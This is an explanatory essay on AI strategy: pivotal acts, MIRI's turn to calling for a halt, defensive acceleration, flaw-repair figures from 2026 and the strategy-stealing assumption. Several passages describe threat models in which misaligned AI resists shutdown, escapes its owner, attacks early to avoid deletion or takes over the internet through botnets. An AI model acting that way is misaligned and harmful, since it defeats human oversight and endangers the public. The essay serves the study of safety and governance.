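Yudkowsky deliberately defined a pivotal act narrowly, as one that makes a large positive difference even a billion years later. He feared that researchers would otherwise justify comfortable projects by pointing to some remote benefit. For example, someone writing about unemployed lorry drivers could argue that unemployment makes countries more hostile and so contributes to an AI arms race.

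To illustrate the definition, he imagines dealing cards from a deck until an ace appears. Red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are catastrophic ones. A card that permanently keeps any ace from appearing would have enormous consequences, though not necessarily good ones. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. Cards that slow the dealing by 1% or raise the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% are not pivotal, although the second would be very welcome. Anthropic's six-week training delay, which outsiders expect to postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, is far from pivotal by this definition.

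Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs. He writes that he doesn't advocate it, because tracking down every GPU would be needlessly difficult to do safely. He uses it as a slight overestimate of how much power an AI would need to stop everybody else. Researchers can then test a proposal for making AI safe by asking whether it would work on a system that powerful. He also says that every pivotal act he knows of is too far outside acceptable politics to propose openly, so he picked one that he could honestly deny wanting.

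Other examples are less destructive. An AI might copy the minds of fifty human researchers into computers and run them 10,000 times as fast as a human brain. In one month, they would have more than 800 years to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Such copies could also monitor AI projects around the world and intervene in the dangerous ones, without destroying everyone else's chips.

Some people think the concept of a pivotal act is misleading. One objection in *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that the concept draws an artificial line between pivotal actions and all others, and encourages people to look for heroic ones. People mostly make complex systems safer through many modest changes, as they did with aviation. But aviation engineers could learn from crashes, and Yudkowsky thinks the AGI equivalent of a crash would kill everyone.

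### An AI strong enough to act and safe enough to use

Yudkowsky denies that "pivotal weak acts" exist, meaning pivotal acts that an AI could perform while too weak to be dangerous. If such an act existed, people could probably do it already. They can't, because other developers don't want to be stopped and are about equally capable. The AI would therefore have to think of something its makers could not.

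The AI's makers would then struggle to check its plan. Yudkowsky goes further and says that humans could not check any pivotal plan. That is too strong as a general rule, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof. But a plan to disable the world's AI chips would depend on how governments, companies and machines reacted, which nobody can verify line by line.

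The AI also couldn't practise a pivotal act. Developers usually train a model on a task by letting it fail many times, but they couldn't do this with burning all GPUs, because people would notice the first attempt. They would have to train the AI on safer tasks and hope that its good behaviour carried over to a much more dangerous one. Limiting its abilities would be hard too. Yudkowsky's analogy is that nobody can build a system that drives only red cars, since the same skill works on blue ones. Similarly, an AI that can find and disable every rival project could use those skills against its makers.

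He sees two ways to make such a system safe, and expects both to fail on a first attempt. The first is to give it exactly the values that humanity would endorse on reflection and let it act without supervision, but he considers those values far too complicated to get right the first time. The second is to build a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction and shutdown even if its aims are slightly wrong. But an AI can achieve almost any aim better if nobody switches it off, so a developer that wants to use AI to stop all its rivals would first have to find a way to keep its own AI from resisting shutdown. MIRI tried to write down a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to bring the shutdown about, and failed.

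Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The Hugging Face break-in and the problems that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that even modest limits are hard to achieve, and these systems were much weaker than a pivotal act would require.

The claim that there are no weak pivotal acts assumes that the developer acts against everyone's opposition. One reader of a post criticising pivotal acts suggested that technical and political ability can substitute for each other, and that an unlimited amount of either would remove the need for the other. With some help from governments, a weaker and safer system might be enough. Inspectors with legal access to data centres, for example, would need far less from AI than a company trying to disable those centres in secret.

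### Whether the plan makes the race worse

In the post *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022), AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that somebody will eventually build an unsafe one if the world allows it. He rejects the conclusion that the first developer to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down the others by force, for example by hacking rivals and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, or threatening them until they stop.

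His main objection is that such a plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents, and other institutions would not want to work with them. As staff came and went, employees would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. Rivals would hear of the plan from people who left, fear for their property and even their safety, and take more risks to build AGI first. If the company did build a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could stop them.

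Critch also thinks the argument wrongly assumes that the developer must do everything itself. Before it has AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who did not believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate everyone. He supports building ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan them. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to believe in pivotal acts.

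A reader replied that Critch had misidentified the disagreement, because people who favour pivotal acts have generally considered governments but doubt that they will listen. The reader added that saying "humanity should do X" gives nobody a plan. Four years later, the evidence is mixed. Accidents and demonstrations have got officials involved, much as Critch expected, and the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI incidents, but neither country has accepted a limit on how capable AI may become.

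How much the plan's harm matters depends on how bad things look without it. As an invented example, suppose a developer has a 30% chance of reaching the necessary capability before its six rivals, and its AI then has a 20% chance of doing the job safely. The plan has a 6% chance of success. Suppose also that each rival has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the plan raises this to 11% by frightening the rival into hurrying.

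| Each rival's risk, without the plan and with it | Total risk without the plan | Total risk with the plan, if failed attempts do no harm | Total risk with the plan, if every failed attempt is a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, rising to 11% | 47% | 47% | 59% |
| 50%, rising to 55% | 98% | 93% | 93% |

In the first row, the plan gains nothing at best and may do great harm. In the second, disaster is almost certain anyway, so a small chance of success outweighs everything else. Defenders of pivotal acts mostly have expectations like those in the second row, although one objected to the idea that a pivotal act is a desperate gamble and compared it to the particular key that opens a particular lock.

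### A pivotal process with many participants

Two months later Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He agreed that the world needs a large change of direction but wanted many institutions to bring it about together. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters disables any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built and installed parts of it in their own territory. Critch considers a process safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because it doesn't alarm everyone.

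Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are.

A reader who had worked on secure hardware and software pointed out that the system would have to recognise a rogue AI from its network traffic, which nobody knows how to do reliably. If it reacted too readily, it would destroy innocent people's equipment, possibly in another country. If it reacted too slowly, a rogue AI could escape without hacking anything. Human review could reduce the number of mistaken attacks. Yudkowsky's questions have better answers if the process starts with large data centres, which inspectors can find and visit. MIRI's later draft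 treaty starts there and explicitly includes force as a last resort.

Another defender of pivotal acts worried about delay, because every extra participant adds a point at which a plan can fail and careful developers are probably already slower than careless ones. He distinguished an action that is unlikely to cause harm from one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. For example, when American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they kept faulty tests from hurting anyone, but the shortage of tests did much more damage. He welcomed pivotal processes but didn't want people to be ashamed to discuss pivotal acts, even if there was only a 10% chance that one would be necessary. A critic in the same discussion estimated a chance of about 2 to 5% that a planned pivotal act would be the solution.

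### Legitimacy and war

Even a successful pivotal act would let a few people decide the future for everyone else. They would have no mandate from the billions affected, and no court or electorate could remove them. Bostrom's warning about bad singletons applies because factories could replace destroyed chips within years. The group would have to keep watching for new chips and destroying them, or hand the job to somebody with the authority to do it.

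The unilateralist's curse also applies, since the first developer to trust its AI with the job is probably the one that most overestimates how safe its system is. In the discussion of Critch's first post, a reader objected to the word "legitimate" for regulation because it can suggest that official approval makes a policy right. Critch agreed and wrote of "consensual actors" instead. He thereby conceded that official bodies can be wrong, but kept his main point that people should have a say in what others do to them.

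Destroying another country's chips would be an attack on that country. A nuclear-armed government might retaliate, or attack first if it learned of the plan. A developer planning a pivotal act would also be an obvious target for the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect. It would therefore have to keep the plan secret, including from the outside evaluators who are supposed to check whether its AI is safe.

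A private company probably couldn't keep control of such a project. Its own government would have a strong reason to take over a system that could disable other countries' computers. The project would then become part of a national race for supremacy, which some Americans openly favour. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Supporters hope that democracies will reach AGI first and use the lead to protect themselves. A government has a better claim than a company to act for its own citizens, but it has no such claim to act for the citizens of other countries.

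A lead could also strengthen its owner's position in negotiations. A government that was ahead could offer to stop if others accepted inspections, much as the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly in 1946. Negotiating avoids most of the objections to a pivotal act, but the 1946 offer failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later.

### How MIRI came to call for a halt

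MIRI's founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It later tried several lines of technical research, and by the end of 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that the latest one had "largely failed".

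Malo Bourgon, who succeeded him, announced in January 2024 that MIRI would now aim for major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains that until recently MIRI had much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation" than in an international agreement, because an agreement would be so hard to reach and enforce. That description fits a pivotal act well, though Bourgon does not use the term.

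Bourgon gives two reasons for the change. The first is that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In a late 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. The second is that the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. An article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

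MIRI's newsletter described agreements between governments as more hopeful only in relative terms, and Bourgon wrote that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, though every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. By May 2024, Duleba's *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* gave the goal as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

Most of the reasoning behind pivotal acts stayed the same. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that restraint by the big developers could only postpone disaster unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere, and the treaty MIRI drafted in 2025 would restrict both. But he changed his mind about which was less unlikely, a worldwide agreement or an AI that could safely make one unnecessary. Critch had made a similar case for relying on governments in 2022, though he was more hopeful about them. One MIRI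 staff member disagreed with the new priorities and wanted the institute to keep concentrating on research, with more of it aimed at safety standards and at decision-makers inside AI companies.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt to align superintelligence at all. They would use a halt to make humans smarter, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave the problem to those smarter humans. This keeps part of an earlier pivotal-act idea, in which an AGI would create the copies while rivals kept developing AI. After a halt, human researchers would have to develop the technology themselves, which could take decades.

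As a fallback, MIRI wants governments that are unwilling to stop AI development now to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decide they must.

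## Defensive AI: protecting against systems that nobody stopped

If governments don't halt AI development and no developer can stop the others, somebody may eventually build a dangerous system that nobody switches off in time. Defensive AI means using AI to help society withstand such systems. It might repair software before a hostile AI can break in, spot an engineered disease early, or catch AI agents that are running without permission.

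This approach needs much less agreement than a treaty. A hospital that filters its air is safer whatever AI developers in other countries do. But the defences have to work against systems whose makers are careless or hostile, and improve as fast as those systems do.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The name plays on "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), a movement that wants to speed up nearly all technology. Buterin would mainly speed up technologies that protect people. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that these should shift the balance toward defence without giving more power to central authorities. He sorts them into four areas.

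| Area | What the defences protect against | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Attacks on people and infrastructure | Solar panels and batteries that keep working if the grid fails |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, testing of wastewater, vaccines that any modern hospital could make |
| Cyber | Break-ins and theft of data | Secure software, and proofs that confirm a fact without revealing the data behind it |
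| Information | Manipulation and false claims | Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add corrections to posts |

Buterin thinks that free societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects conflict until the strongest party takes over and offers everyone else protection. He thinks that central authorities can also be dangerous, for example when governments fund risky virus research. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. Buterin cites this as an extreme case of what people may accept for safety.

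### When defence keeps up with attack

A defender usually has many weak points, and an attacker may need to breach only one. If there are *n* weak points and each holds with probability *p*, independently of the others, they all hold with probability *p*^*n*. A hundred weak points that are each 99% secure all hold only about 37% of the time. To raise that to 99%, each would have to be about 99.99% secure.

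*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for what it calls the "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one area, and winning there is enough to take over the world, defences elsewhere do not matter. The post proposes putting several imperfect layers of defence on every route to takeover, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up.

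If each layer independently fails 20% of the time, an attacker gets through *k* layers with probability 0.2^*k*, and the defense holds on all *n* routes with probability (1 − 0.2^*k*)^*n*.

| Layers on each route | 10 routes all hold | 100 routes all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | Almost never |
| 2 | 66% | 2% |
| 3 | 92% | 45% |
| 4 | 98% | 85% |

A few extra layers help a great deal, provided that every route has them. If all ten routes have three layers, the chance that every route holds is 92%. If one of the ten has only a single layer, that chance falls to 74%. The layers must also fail for different reasons. If the same AI model runs all of them, one trick may defeat them all.

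Defenders must also be able to afford to keep up with attackers. If defenders have a budget *D* and spend *d* to close each weak point, while attackers have a budget *A* and spend *a* to find each one, defenders keep up roughly when *D*/*A* is at least *d*/*a*. Defenders with twenty times the attackers' money can afford repairs that cost up to twenty times as much as finding a flaw. Software gives defenders one advantage, because a repair lasts and protects everyone who installs it.

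Defenders also need to repair flaws quickly. Suppose attackers would need *m* days on average to discover a particular flaw, and defenders take *r* days to repair it after they find it. The chance that attackers discover it before the repair is 1 − e^(−*r*/*m*). If *m* is 100 days, this chance is about 10% for a ten-day repair and 59% for a ninety-day repair. If better AI cuts *m* to 20 days, the chances rise to 39% and 99%. AI that speeds up the search for flaws but not repairs therefore leaves defenders worse off once attackers have it too.

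### The software flaws of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model so that they could secure important software before attackers had a comparable model. About 50 partners joined the project, called Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. The work was now slowed by checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than by finding them.

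Anthropic (2026) also publishes figures on flaws that its models found in open-source software between 1 November 2025 and 2 November 2026. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
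| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a repair | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to the maintainers without an outside review, so some of them may be mistaken. The maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the reported flaws, and about one in sixty of the possible flaws.

The security firm VulnCheck looked at the project's public ledger about five months after the launch and found that maintainers had fixed 202 flaws, or 0.8%. The November figure is three times as high, though the two counts may not use the same method. At the year's average of about 52 repairs a month, maintainers would need seven years to deal with the reports they already have. They are probably working faster now, since most of the reports are recent.

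In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the spring figures. He could not understand why maintainers had repaired almost none of the flaws, and he criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Few flaws had been repaired partly because much of the work still depends on people. Reviewers at six outside firms have to reproduce each flaw, and the maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to make sure a repair does not break anything else. A commenter on Schneier's post relayed the question of why Anthropic didn't attach a repair to each report. AI can write repairs, but someone still has to check and install them. Anthropic's count of repairs does not track whether users have installed them.

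The danger of the backlog depends on how soon attackers get equally good tools. The leading Chinese open-weight developers will match Mythos Preview in the spring of 2027, according to scaling01's forecast. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers may already have equally good tools, and defenders never had much of a head start. In the past, attackers have exploited only a small share of known flaws, so most of the backlog may never cause harm. But AI could make it easy to exploit many more of them.

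### Detecting engineered diseases

Buterin illustrates his approach with an imagined outbreak in 2042. Wastewater tests and analysis of social media pick up new diseases early. Within a day of scientists identifying a new virus, people can update their pocket air testers to recognise it. Instructions for making a vaccine follow within weeks. At first most people do nothing special, because buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people follow simple advice to put on a mask when an air tester detects the virus and stay home if they test positive, and two months later the disease has disappeared.

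An outbreak disappears when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose each would infect four people without any defences. If filtered air halves this, and 60% of people wear masks or stay home effectively enough to stop passing on the virus, the number falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. If only 40% do, the number is 1.2 and the outbreak grows. Early warning matters because outbreaks grow exponentially at first. If cases double every three days, officials who detect a disease fifteen days earlier face about one thirty-second as many infections.

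Amodei supports most of these measures, including far-UVC lamps, which use a kind of ultraviolet light to kill germs in the air. But he thinks attackers have the advantage in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while defenders have to organise testing, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people quickly. Until technology changes this, he would rely mainly on preventing attacks, partly through safeguards that stop AI models from helping to make biological weapons.

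Those safeguards do not help when the model belongs to a careless developer or when its weights are public. Other checks work whichever model an attacker uses, such as requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen requests for dangerous sequences. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. When he wrote in January 2026, American federal law did not require screening.

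Regulatory approval further delays vaccines and drugs. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, and he thinks faster approval may help with biodefence. Air filters and far-UVC lamps have an advantage because people can install them before an outbreak, without knowing which disease is coming.

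### Watching for rogue AI

After the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei worried that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Defenders would have to notice such agents before they could stop them.

Developers can watch the agents on their own servers, and several now do. Agents that have copied themselves elsewhere are harder to deal with, because a defender may not be allowed to follow them. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* compares the organisations that could run a defensive AI. A security company can protect its clients' computers but has few rights over anyone else's. The police have wider powers, but can generally use them only after someone breaks the law and only on their own territory. An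 army or intelligence service could act abroad, but would risk starting a war. A hostile AI can ignore these limits, hack into servers and spend stolen money.

Defenders also have advantages from working within the law, such as money, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. If an AI has escaped from its owner, the owner will probably give permission to shut it down. Shutting it down is harder if the owner thinks it is harmless or wants it to take over.

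Buterin suggests that if an AI hijacks equipment while causing a catastrophe, the equipment's owner or operator should be liable for part of the damages. This would give companies a strong incentive to secure their computers and laboratories. But he acknowledges that lawsuits cannot restrain armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligence. Amodei and Mowshowitz support liability for AI companies but think it is not enough without regulation.

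### Keeping careful developers ahead

Buterin wants defences that work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Amodei's approach depends much more on who is in charge. He argues that drones, cyberdefence and protection against propaganda can counter an authoritarian state's AI only if the defenders have comparably powerful AI, so he wants democracies to have it and to keep their lead over China. In November 2026 he applied similar reasoning to other dangerous systems, writing that carefully built AI would probably be among "our best tools for defending" against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

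This argument gives the careful developer a reason to keep building. Amodei says his strategy does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But a defender who needs comparably powerful AI cannot fall far behind, and if each generation of AI helps to build the next, as he also warns, a small gap may grow quickly. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls the plan to keep democracies ahead fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He thinks people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so the winner of the race would have a system it could not control.

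Amodei proposes slowing all frontier AI development so that safety work and defences can catch up, but only as far as the lead over China allows. How much the delay would help defenders depends on how they use it. If maintainers repaired thousands of software flaws in those few months, the repairs would help against every later model, whoever built it.

Democracies could also misuse the same tools. Amodei compares their AI to an immune system that might turn on the body, and he wants to ban democracies from using it for mass surveillance of their own citizens.

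### The strategy-stealing assumption

Defenders with capable AI must also be able to use it as effectively as their opponents use theirs. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) states this condition as the assumption that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size can use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of influence. "Size" means resources such as money and computing power, and the influence must be "flexible", so that people can decide later what to do with it.

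The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from game theory, where you can sometimes prove that a player cannot lose by showing that they could adopt any winning strategy their opponent had. If the assumption holds and well-behaved AIs control 99% of the world's resources, people keep about 99% of the influence over the future. A few misaligned systems would then do limited damage, and nobody would need to stop every developer.

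The assumption can fail if safe AI is slower or more expensive. Suppose well-behaved AIs start with 99% of all resources and double them every year, while misaligned AIs skip safety checks and triple theirs. The two groups would have equal resources after about eleven years. If the misaligned AIs quadrupled their resources every year, this would take less than seven years.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the assumption with Christiano, argued that people make mistakes about what they want and how to get it. An AI that respects those mistakes because it was designed to accept correction may do worse than a misaligned AI that plans far ahead and answers to nobody. People may also be unable to copy a strategy they do not understand. Christiano replied that users could give a correctable AI a quite general instruction, such as to acquire influence that they can apply later, and the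 AI would work out the details while leaving them in control. He agreed that some people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

Copying also fails when one side cares more about avoiding destruction. Suppose two equally strong sides take turns, and each has one opportunity to use a weapon that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of killing everyone. If neither uses it, each side has an even chance of winning. The careful side, which goes first, scores 3 if it wins, 2 if the other side wins and 0 if everyone dies. The reckless side scores 3 if it wins and 0 otherwise.

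On its turn, the reckless side expects 1.8 from using the weapon and 1.5 from holding back, so it will use it. The careful side therefore expects 1.2 if it waits, 1.8 if it strikes first and 2 if it surrenders, so it surrenders even though it is just as strong as its opponent. A misaligned AI that does not need air, food or living people would have the same advantage if it threatened to release a plague, because humans could not make the same threat without endangering themselves.

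Dai pointed out that if the assumption is false and too hard to make true, people would do better to work on something else. His two alternatives were to gain a big enough advantage to keep unaligned AIs from arising, which is close to a pivotal act, or to get the world's governments to jointly prevent them.

### What if the attacker is much stronger?

In his original essay, Buterin drew confidence from how later technology reduced serious problems such as smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. But people had years to notice and respond to those problems, and they might not have years if a superintelligence attacked.

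Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that even powerful, friendly AI would be enough for defence. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that attack may be easier than defence, and that people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it do what defence requires. He thinks better cybersecurity, international coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems. He suggests the feasible options may all be extreme, such as using force to stop anyone from building AGI, or relying on a friendly AGI that does not accept correction.

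The first hostile systems may be much weaker than a superintelligence. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that a misaligned model might attack early, despite poor odds, if it expected its makers to delete or replace it soon. Ordinary defences could defeat such an attempt, and people would learn from it. But a system that waited until its position was strong might overcome defences tested only against weaker attackers.

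Buterin thought the most convincing criticism of his first essay was that people could not finish all these defences in time if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three. He therefore added a way to slow AI down. If legal liability were not enough, he would want to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need new electronic signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of the military. Without all three, every such chip would stop.

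This "soft pause" would not affect ordinary computers, so some dangerous models could keep running. Buterin thinks it would still gain valuable time, because people who know they are in an emergency can do far more in a year than usual. But it would require governments to agree on how chips are made, and he had proposed defensive acceleration partly to avoid relying on central authorities.

### Tools that also help attackers

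A model that finds software flaws for a repair team can also find them for a thief, and the knowledge that helps scientists design a vaccine may help someone make a disease more dangerous. Defenders can reduce this problem by controlling who gets the information first. Anthropic limits access to its strongest flaw-finding models and withholds the details of each flaw until a disclosure deadline has passed. Before then, it publishes a short code computed from the details, so that anyone can later check that it had found the flaw when it claimed. But attackers can study a public repair to find the flaw, which puts users who have not yet installed the repair at greater risk.

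Buterin favours tools that are much better at protecting than at destroying. Air filters, masks and well-secured software qualify, but other defences do not. Amodei notes that drones have been essential to Ukraine's defence, but fully autonomous ones could let a handful of people control an army without relying on soldiers to obey them. Monitoring for rogue AI has a similar problem, since a system that can find a hidden AI on anyone's computer could also find a dissident's files.
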